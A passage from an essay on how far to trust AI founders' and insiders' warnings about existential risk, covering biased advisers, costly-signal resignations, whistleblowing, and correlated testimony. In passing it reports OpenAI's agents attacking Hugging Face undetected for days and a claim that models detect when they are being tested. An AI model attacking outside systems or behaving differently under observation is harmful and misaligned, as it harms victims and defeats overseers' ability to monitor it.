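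Finally, Alexander argues that such a marketing plot would be stupid. The warnings do seem to have hurt the industry. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A founder's own warnings could help show what he knew. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Kinzinger, in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, blames much of the public hostility to data centres on the industry's frightening predictions.

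None of this kept investors away. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share and ended up charging $83, even though its prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so that warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. The founders sold only about 23 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), which is just over 1% of what they owned, so a brief jump in the price would have earned them little cash. That makes a deliberate plot less likely, but Serazio's accusation doesn't require one.

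### Calvert's biased adviser

A warning is much stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests than when it serves them. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert explained why a sensible leader might choose an adviser with a known bias. Advisers reduce complicated evidence to a simple recommendation. If an adviser known to favour a project recommends against it, they have probably seen strong evidence against it, whereas a neutral adviser might do so because of slight doubts. The leader learns much less when the biased adviser recommends the project.

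Suppose one speaker benefits from warning about AI and another loses from doing so. The probabilities in this table are invented. The listener starts out giving the risk claim a 30% chance of being true.

| | Chance of warning if the claim is true | Chance of warning if it is false | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Listener's 30% becomes | Likelihood ratio of no warning | Listener's 30% becomes |
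|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker who gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% | 0.25 | 10% |
| Speaker who loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 72% | 0.74 | 24% |

A warning from the speaker who loses by it is four times as strong as evidence as one from the speaker who gains. Silence is stronger evidence when it comes from the speaker who would gain by warning, so if founders really do profit from alarm, a founder who stays quiet is giving strong evidence that the danger is small.

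A listener often can't tell whether warnings help or hurt a founder. If the two are equally likely, the chance of a warning is 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.325 when it is false. That ratio of about 1.85 raises the listener's probability from 30% to 44%, which is much closer to the 39% for a founder helped by warnings than to the 72% for one hurt by them. People who profit from warnings give them more often, so a warning of unknown motive probably came from one of them.

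Whether Amodei's warnings look like marketing depends on the warning. In September he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. That is frightening, but he is also telling investors how powerful AI is about to become, so the statement belongs nearer the top row of the table. His statement that Anthropic should hold back its own models belongs nearer the bottom row, provided the company then does so.

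### Why do they keep building?

Founders who warn about AI might keep building it for several reasons, each of which predicts different behaviour. They might not believe their own warnings, and many people take the continued building as proof of this. They might also feel trapped in a race, or think the world is safer with them taking part.

A founder who secretly thought the danger was negligible would talk about safety but avoid giving up anything valuable for it. Anthropic has given up some things. Amodei says it held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead. In November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 to follow.

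It is hard to tell how much the delay cost Anthropic. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in October, as a business risk, and it released two new models ten days before the listing. The blogger still believes something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with his essay, but investors clearly didn't see the delay as a disaster.

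The companies' pledge to let in outside evaluators is a similar case. Amodei promised evaluators employee-level access, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within a day. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, both companies were letting evaluators in by the time of Amodei's second essay, but with less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Disbelief in their own warnings would explain why the companies fell short, but so would ordinary caution about trade secrets.

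A founder who felt trapped in a race would refuse to stop alone, because less careful rivals would carry on, but would welcome binding rules that stopped everyone. Much of Amodei's September plan fits this pattern. He committed Anthropic to outside evaluators at once and left limits on the speed of progress to agreements between companies and governments. Google gave him some reason to worry about rivals. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article Freedom Bunker reposted from another site.

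But the race can't be his only reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone kept from pausing only by the race would think a pause infeasible but still want one. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every developer in the world took part.

His words best fit a founder who is confident that he can build AI safely. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He hopes that a successful and careful company will shame or tempt others into copying it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. A founder who thinks like this would stay near the front of the field, spend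 heavily on safety, and support moderate rules but not a ban. He might also wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors, as Anthropic now does, while proposing a law that would require him and his competitors to wait 60 to 90 days.

Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be, or how he would find out he was wrong. Stopping would also be extremely expensive. Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing power, about twenty years of revenue at the rate it earned in the first nine months of 2026, although that revenue is growing very fast. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety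 after record IPO*. He probably meant it, but he has an enormous incentive to keep concluding that his company is safe enough. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it was developing AI safely, and Sutskever later left to start a company devoted to safe superintelligence, but at most one of these companies can be the safest builder.

None of this shows how large a founder thinks the danger is. If Amodei believed the chance of catastrophe was 20% without Anthropic and 18% with it, he could keep building and honestly accept the risk claim. Someone who put both figures at 1% would keep building too. The decision depends on how the company changes the risk, and a founder with a fortune at stake will find it easy to believe that his company lowers it.

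Even people who are sure AI is dangerous disagree about whether someone building it should quit. Alexander argues against "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA) because he thinks it would make things worse if the race continued anyway. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Because believers disagree, continuing to build is only weak evidence of disbelief. Disbelief is much harder to reconcile with an employee giving up valuable shares to leave.

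### Reassurance can pay too

In 2023, LeCun worked at Meta, which was giving away its models and stood to lose from rules that restricted open-source AI. He now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander. His lack of alarm about AI therefore deserves the same skepticism as a founder's warnings.

During the argument that Ng started, however, LeCun said he thought some of the technology leaders were "genuinely worried" about existential risk, although he also thought they were wrong and suffered from a superiority complex. Agreeing with Ng that they were lying would have helped his own side more, so by Calvert's reasoning LeCun is one of the better witnesses to the founders' sincerity.

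Before he had an AI company, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In 2026, as the head of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that its new model Astra was not an existential threat. These statements are compatible, because the first was about future systems and the second was about a single product. But a listener who discounts the warning because Altman later sold AI should discount the reassurance more, because he was already selling AI when he gave it.

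## What do resignations and insider testimony add?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two months before he would have received his first shares. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. Founders get rich if their companies do well, so a warning from someone who gave up money ought to be easier to trust. How much easier depends on what the person gave up and what they had been able to see.

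### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who did not believe what it conveys. The economist Michael Spence used the idea in 1973 to explain why employers care about degrees. Employers can infer from a degree that a graduate is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would have found it too hard to finish.

Resigning in protest works the same way under one condition. Let C be what the person gives up by leaving. Let B be what leaving and speaking out is worth to someone who believes the warning, and P what it is worth to someone who is pretending, for instance in fame or a better job. The resignation separates believers from pretenders only if

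P < C < B

If the person gives up very little, a pretender might do it too.

Even a perfect signal of this kind proves only that the speaker is sincere. People have died for religions that contradict one another, and they can't all have been right. Suppose a researcher has a 20% chance of sincerely warning the public if the risk claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, plus a 5% chance in either case of giving the warning without meaning it. The likelihood ratio is 25 to 15, or about 1.7, so a listener who thought the claim 30% likely should now think it about 42% likely. If the researcher also makes a sacrifice that no insincere person would make, the 5% drops out, the ratio becomes 2, and the listener's estimate rises to about 46% instead.

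The sacrifice therefore raised the listener's estimate by four percentage points. It would have a larger effect on a more suspicious listener. Someone who puts the chance of an insincere warning at 40% would move only to 34% without the sacrifice, but to the same 46% with it. No sacrifice could raise either listener's estimate above 46%, because that limit depends on how well sincere researchers judge the danger.

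### Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. *The New York Times* valued his shares at about $1.7 million, and he wrote on LessWrong that they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

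Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end. After Vox published the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the agreements. That doesn't weaken the signal, which depends on what he expected when he refused to sign. Many people who resign have no way to keep everything, but he could have done so by signing and staying quiet, so he risked the money to be free to criticise OpenAI. It is hard to think of a selfish reason that would have been worth risking most of a family's wealth. His published forecasts are better evidence of whether he is also a good judge of AI than his willingness to risk his shares.

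### What Coxon gave up and what he claimed

Coxon's sacrifice is harder to value. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees' stock there doesn't start to vest until they have stayed for six. If he had waited until early November, he would have owned shares just before a record stock market listing and could still have given the same warning. Someone who only wanted attention would probably have waited. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he said the financial cost barely affected his decision.

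But he still holds shares in OpenAI, an earlier employer. When a political scientist asked him at a Stanford event in November why he didn't give them up, he answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money". NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* also reports that he isn't sure he was right to leave and might go back to an AI company. Leaving a job is a smaller sacrifice if one can return to it. His financial interest in OpenAI is ambiguous, because the shares probably lose value if Congress acts on his warning and may gain value if the warning only makes AI look powerful.

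Coxon wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

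Coxon published no emails or screenshots and described no specific misconduct. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, gives him credit for losing his shares but complains that his post was too vague for regulators to act on. She quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed nothing that wasn't public. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His central charge was therefore a prediction, which an outsider who understands competition could make almost as well.

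His account of how he went public is also in dispute. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) relays a Pirate Wires report that a communications firm representing Eliezer Yudkowsky sent an email on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, trying to book him for an interview. That same day a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with any third parties, and he said, "Not at all." He later told *The Washington Post* that he had not worked with any organisation before posting, though about ten people in a group chat had helped to spread the post. RedState is a partisan outlet, and because the email came after the post, it is compatible with what he told the *Post*. It is harder to reconcile with "Not at all". If he did have professional help, that would be a reason to doubt his candour about publicity and the independence of his message.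 It would be little reason to think he was faking his fear, since people who are sincerely afraid may also hire publicists.

### Leaving for other reasons

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 after several years of work on alignment. When Coxon's post appeared, Turner wrote that many researchers did believe they were building something that could kill everyone, and that "it was literally my day job to think about how to stop that" (NDTV, 2026). Mills notes that the researchers who had resigned from Google over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. So Turner probably gave up less than Coxon, but he had spent years on the problem, whereas Coxon had moved from training models to safety research only a week before he resigned. This trade-off is common because people who stay longer learn more but have also secured more of their shares by the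 time they leave.

Many departures are about something other than extinction risk. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in 2026 over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 because he thought OpenAI's economic research team had become a propaganda operation that played down job losses, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI accusé d'autocensure*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who oversaw catastrophic risks at OpenAI, gave up that post in 2025 to become an intern on one of its healthcare teams. He said he wanted to write code again after eleven years, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

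Resignations over safety can easily be counted together with departures for other reasons. When Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he wrote that "the world is in peril". MyPrivacy.blog grouped his departure with those of two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI that week as a "safety exodus", although people leave start-ups for many reasons. A reader should check the stated reason for a departure before counting it as a safety resignation.

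### What do insiders know?

If insiders have seen alarming things that outsiders haven't, their fear is evidence of those things, even when they can't describe them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to estimate the size of this advantage in 2026. *How useful is the information you get*, which he wrote with Anders, describes a hypothetical crystal ball that shows Shlegeris everything he will know some months from now. He estimates that seeing 2.5 months ahead would be as useful to him, for making AI go well, as the private information he would get by working at a leading company. The employees he asked gave similar answers, but he isn't very sure of the figure and would like someone to do a proper survey.

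He thinks the most important private knowledge concerns safety work and the people who do it. Employees know how their company trains a model's character, what alignment problems come up, and how staff fix them. They can also see how colleagues react to signs of a model misbehaving, and whether managers are likely to decide well under pressure. Some employees told him this knowledge had moderately changed their view of the risk, while others said it had made little difference.

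He thinks advance knowledge of what models can do matters less, and it has become rarer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length, secret for about ten months. Competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after testing them. Insiders can also be surprised, and ChatGPT's success seems to have astonished even the people who built it.

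Algorithms and network designs come last. Developers who publish their models' weights are not far behind those who keep them secret, so Shlegeris doubts that the secretive companies are hiding much. There have been exceptions, such as when staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to balance a model's size against its training data before Google DeepMind published the finding. Knowing this would have helped outsiders predict progress. But he thinks most of what anyone knows about misalignment doesn't depend on such details.

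Readers replying to Buck and Anders pointed to things the estimate leaves out. One wrote that people inside a company may work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Another said that employees learn things from running their own experiments that they couldn't learn from reading the company's files. Employment can also narrow a person's view, because staff who think their company has the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it.

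Shlegeris is also an unusually well-informed outsider who hears industry gossip and talks to company researchers all the time. A senator would gain far more than 2.5 months from an hour with Coxon, but would gain nearly as much from an hour with Shlegeris, who has no shares in an AI company to lose. If his estimate is roughly right, insiders' fear of extinction rests mostly on arguments and evidence that outside specialists also have, and insiders' private knowledge adds only a little to what those specialists can say.

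An employee who says that nothing alarming is happening inside an AI company may simply not know. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source only on 20 July, according to the technical report it published in August. The National also reports that the developers had not detected the attack. So for about a week, OpenAI's staff knew no more than the victim about one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

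Insiders' advantage could grow. Shlegeris expects that if one company pulls far ahead, perhaps because its AI speeds up its own research, it will feel less pressure to release its models and will become more secretive. There were signs of this in November. Parekh relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely. If the companies keep such models for their own use, insiders will have seen systems that nobody else can test, and an estimate made in early 2026 will be too low.

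### What keeps insiders quiet

Outsiders hear only from insiders who are willing and able to speak. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was too narrow because it mainly covers illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

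The law has improved since then, mainly for people who report to an authority. The European Union began protecting people who report breaches of its AI Act in August 2026, according to the timetable that Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, described in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Koch called American law a patchwork. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the gravest risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. It would probably have done little for Coxon, who trained models until his last week and then gave the public a general warning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Theranos whistleblower says AI lab NDAs are 'likely illegal'* that Tyler Shultz, who helped expose the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, believes AI companies'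 confidentiality agreements are probably illegal. Even if they are, they can still silence employees who can't afford to challenge them in court.

Employees may also be unsure whether and how to report a concern. In a survey by Koch's organisation, most insiders didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half doubted that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and none was confident that regulators would understand it. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Koch, helped test GPT-4 before its release. He took his worries about the testing to OpenAI's board, and the company dropped him from the project.

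In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni denies sharing any company secrets. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports OpenAI's reply that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes a similar accusation from April 2024, when OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over leaks.

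The researchers lost their jobs, but that isn't a costly signal, because they didn't choose it. It also gives them a grievance. Whoever is right, the dismissals probably make the remaining staff more cautious. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three said so in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. If fear keeps employees quiet, their silence is poor evidence that they aren't worried.

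### Who joins and who stays

People who were already afraid of AI are more likely to apply for jobs on safety teams, so a safety researcher may have taken the job because they were alarmed, rather than become alarmed by what they learned there. Coxon's case is slightly better evidence in this respect, because he spent nearly all of his three years building more capable models.

Departures can distort the picture in the other direction. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers accept the risk claim and 20 of them leave. The share among the remaining researchers falls from 40% to 25%, although nobody has changed their mind. If all 20 join a rival that started with the same numbers, the share there rises to 50%. The first company's researchers then seem much less worried than the rival's.

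Several of OpenAI's safety leaders left in 2024. One of them, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, went to Anthropic, which people who had left OpenAI earlier had started. Coxon made the same move because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. His observation that Anthropic's staff take the danger more seriously may well be accurate, but part of the difference comes from who chose to work there.

### The Palisade interviews

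In autumn 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, published video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It recorded 22 interviews and had released 12 when SMARTmania described the project. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called ridiculously high.

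Palisade acknowledges that the group is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had left the company and went on to lead Palisade. The interviews show that some informed people hold these views and how they explain them, but not how common the views are.

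Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers that they should certainly be suspicious of what she said, because the laboratory pays her. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* calls this the most honest answer to the charge that the warnings are marketing. Her advice is good, and it also applies to employees who offer reassurance, for the same reasons as with founders. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work was directly reducing the risk, and that his leaving wouldn't stop the companies from building. An employee who stays may therefore be just as frightened as one who resigns.

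### Hubinger's statement

Evan Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. He gave nothing up by posting that estimate, so it isn't evidence of sincerity the way Kokotajlo's refusal was. He did risk his standing at the company, but outsiders can't tell how large that risk was, since Anthropic's chief executive was also warning about AI.

Hubinger was also speaking against his own interest. People who resign can justify their decision by describing their former employer as dangerous, while Hubinger, who stayed, has a reason to say that things are under control. He said instead that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He leads the team that would have to write much of that plan, so he was also admitting that his own work was unfinished. Coxon's letter is better evidence of how strongly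 its writer felt, but Hubinger's statement is better evidence about the state of alignment research, because he knows much more about it.

His 10% estimate deserves less weight than his remark about the plan. He had given a similar estimate before September, so it was not new evidence for some listeners. According to TechSpot (2026), he also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising when AI improves itself. Nobody at Anthropic has observed a superintelligence, so his estimate is a forecast, and much of it lies outside his expertise in alignment.

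Other employees who replied to Coxon risked even less. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, in a post reproduced by Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that exchange, so he gives up nothing by saying it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, though he found the pace of progress terrifying. His answer is less quotable than a percentage but may more accurately reflect what many insiders think.

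### What outsiders can check

Some of the insiders' claims don't require anyone to trust them.

| Claim | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms threatened earned shares (Kokotajlo) | Verified: Vox published the terms and OpenAI dropped them |
| Many people who build AI believe it could kill everyone (Coxon) | Partly verified: named colleagues agreed in public; an anonymous survey could show how many |
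| The more senior the employee, the more worried (Samuel Marks, Anthropic) | Testable with the same survey |
| Models can tell when someone is testing them (Coxon) | Testable on any released model |
| Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger) | Anthropic could refute it by publishing a plan that independent researchers find convincing |
| Racing companies will skip safety steps (Coxon) | A prediction; outsiders with access to company records could catch it happening |
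| The chance of extinction within a decade is over 10% (Hubinger) | An opinion |

Most claims that outsiders can check are about what people believe or how companies behave, and only a few are about AI itself. If a survey found that every Anthropic employee feared extinction, it would confirm what Coxon said about his colleagues but wouldn't show that they were right.

Insiders could contribute much more by describing particular events. The most useful insider evidence of 2026 was about the Hugging Face attack, which METR and Redwood Research investigated using OpenAI's internal records. They could count the agents involved and read the messages the agents had sent each other. Readers can learn from those findings without having to judge anyone's sincerity. The November claim that unreleased models are too dangerous to release needs the same kind of investigation, because it comes from anonymous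 sources and concerns systems the public can't use. Outside evaluators could examine those models if the companies gave them access. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation. When OpenAI dismissed him, he said he feared the company would pull back from METR. OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

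## How many independent witnesses are there?

Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Neel Nanda, Mary Phuong and Dario Amodei all signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures from employees of AI companies on the day it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Someone who has already counted those five people shouldn't count them again as part of the letter. It is harder to say how much the other 1,129 add, because many of them work together, read the same things and accept the same arguments.

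### When a second opinion adds nothing

Goldman supports his example of the guru and his followers with a calculation. To combine the testimony of two people, X and Y, a listener multiplies two fractions:

likelihood ratio of both = [P(X believes it | true) ÷ P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y believes it | X does, true) ÷ P(Y believes it | X does, false)]

If Y copies whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, because the second bracket is then 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is still 1.

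Take the listener who gave the risk claim a 30% chance and thought a scientist's warning had a likelihood ratio of 2. Ten such warnings from fully independent scientists would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the listener's estimate to 99.8%. If nine of the ten scientists had merely followed the first, the estimate should rise only to 46%.

Goldman describes two ways Y can add evidence. Y might reach the belief by a separate route, such as an experiment of their own. Or Y might start from X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and find that those objections fail. He doubts that listeners should assume independence when they know nothing about how the experts formed their views, because people in one field often share influences.

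David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), thinks Goldman is too hard on followers. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain Coady's example of people who believe a weather forecaster because they know the forecaster's record. These people may know little about weather and still be good judges of forecasters, so a newcomer can treat their trust as evidence. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey made the related argument in 2013 that a follower who checks the source's answer, or at least the source's reliability, gives the answer extra support.

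In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett replies with the example of a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answers in a logic exam. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad checks her work, catching half of her mistakes and never changing a correct answer. His agreement then raises the chance that Beth is right from 83% to 91%. If he checks only that Beth is good at logic, a listener can learn from his opinion of her, but his copied answers add nothing further. In Barnett's view, an extra opinion adds no evidence when a listener could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already known.

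By this test, an AI engineer's deference to Hinton is evidence that Hinton understands neural networks, which we already knew from his prizes. The engineer's trust would be more informative if they could also vouch for his judgement about governments, but few engineers can.

People's judgments can be completely dependent on one another even if the people have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chick's sex by its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. One person uses an equally reliable method based on head movements and disagrees with all of them. A bystander should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions have only applied one method many times.

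Arguments about AI can spread in the same way. In their comments on the July letter, Dawn Song of Meta, Danny Sawyer of Google and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines all argue that nobody should have to invent a way of pacing AI in the middle of a crisis. They work for three different companies, but a flaw in that argument would make all three wrong. The same applies to everyone who fears AI because they think a system with almost any goal would seek more control. Each careful reader who looks for a mistake in that argument and finds none adds a little support, but less if earlier readers looked in the same places.

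### How a cascade starts

A field can reach a consensus based on very little evidence even if everyone in it reasons well. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how in 1992 and called the result an informational cascade. Suppose researchers take turns saying publicly whether AI is dangerous. At first, they consider both answers equally likely. Each has one private piece of evidence, which has a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right answer, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

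1. Ana's evidence points to danger, so she says that AI is dangerous.
2. Ben's evidence also points to danger, so he agrees. (If it had pointed to safety, it would have cancelled out Ana's, and we can assume he would have gone with his own.)
3. Carla's evidence points to safety. But she can work out that Ana and Ben both had evidence of danger, which outweighs hers, so she agrees with them.
4. Dev realises that Carla would have agreed whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her. He is now in the position she was in, and he agrees too, as does everyone after him.

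After a thousand researchers have spoken, a listener still has only Ana's and Ben's evidence. Each piece has a likelihood ratio of 2, so together they turn even odds into odds of 4 to 1, which leaves a 20% chance that all thousand are wrong. If the researchers had pooled their private evidence, they would almost certainly have found the right answer.

A cascade can just as easily spread calm as alarm. Before 2023, a young researcher with doubts about safety could see that nearly every famous AI researcher was untroubled, and might reasonably have kept quiet. Cascades are also fragile, because people who know that a consensus rests on little evidence will abandon it when something new and public contradicts it. ChatGPT may have led some researchers to do so.

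Real researchers can escape a cascade by saying what they have seen as well as what they conclude. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes the names of the July letter's signers and the public comments that seventy of them left. Matthew Rahtz of Google writes that the recent pace of progress has shocked him even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Alex Cloud of Anthropic says he wrote his own code a year earlier and now instructs Claude instead. Song cites tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, by contrast, mentions that many experts think an intelligence explosion is plausible within two years, and a reader may have already counted those experts.

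Rahtz, Cloud and Song all report on how capable AI has become, which is only one part of the case for existential risk. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on alignment at Google, addresses control. He says researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

### The effective number of witnesses

Statisticians have a formula for how much a crowd's shared errors reduce its value. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, their errors are typically the same size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. If r is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1 everyone makes the same error. Averaging cancels out errors that point in different directions, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares. If each person's average squared error is s², the average squared error of the group's mean is

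s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

For m people with unrelated errors it would be s² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would do as well as the group:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten witnesses with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent witnesses. The letter's 1,134 signers, with a correlation of 0.3, would count as 1,134 ÷ 340.9, or about 3.3. The first ten signers would count as 2.7, so the other 1,124 would add only about 0.6. No matter how many people sign, the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation.

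These correlations are only illustrations. Nobody has measured r for AI researchers' estimates of existential risk, and nobody can measure it directly without knowing the right answers. Measuring how often the researchers agree isn't enough, because good judges often agree by being right. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated, but two colleagues at Anthropic probably share more errors with each other than with someone at Meta. It also applies to numerical estimates, and a signature isn't one. Still, the formula shows that r matters much more than whether a letter has a hundred signatures or a thousand.

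They may even do better to consult less skilled people. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), a paper on averaging forecasts, cites a 1978 result by Robin Hogarth that independent judges can outperform more expert judges whose errors are correlated. If each expert has an average squared error of s² and the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten experts' estimates gives an average squared error of 0.55 s². Averaging the estimates of three independent judges, each with an average squared error of 1.5 s², does slightly better, at 0.5 s².

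### Who knows whom

The pioneers are closely connected. Hinton supervised Sutskever's doctorate in Toronto, and LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton there. Bengio relies on Hinton's 2023 Cambridge lecture for the argument that human-level AI would soon become superhuman.

Bengio signed the open letter calling for a pause in March 2023, before Hinton had left Google, so he didn't simply copy Hinton's alarm. But they were both reacting to the same new chatbots. If they both read too much into how well those chatbots wrote, their agreement doesn't protect a listener against that mistake.

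Suppose that once Hinton had turned, Bengio had a 70% chance of turning if the risk claim was true and a 50% chance if it was false. Bengio's turn then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, instead of the 2 it would have if it were independent of Hinton's. Together, the two turns raise the listener's probability that the claim is true from 30% to about 55%, compared with 63% if they were independent.

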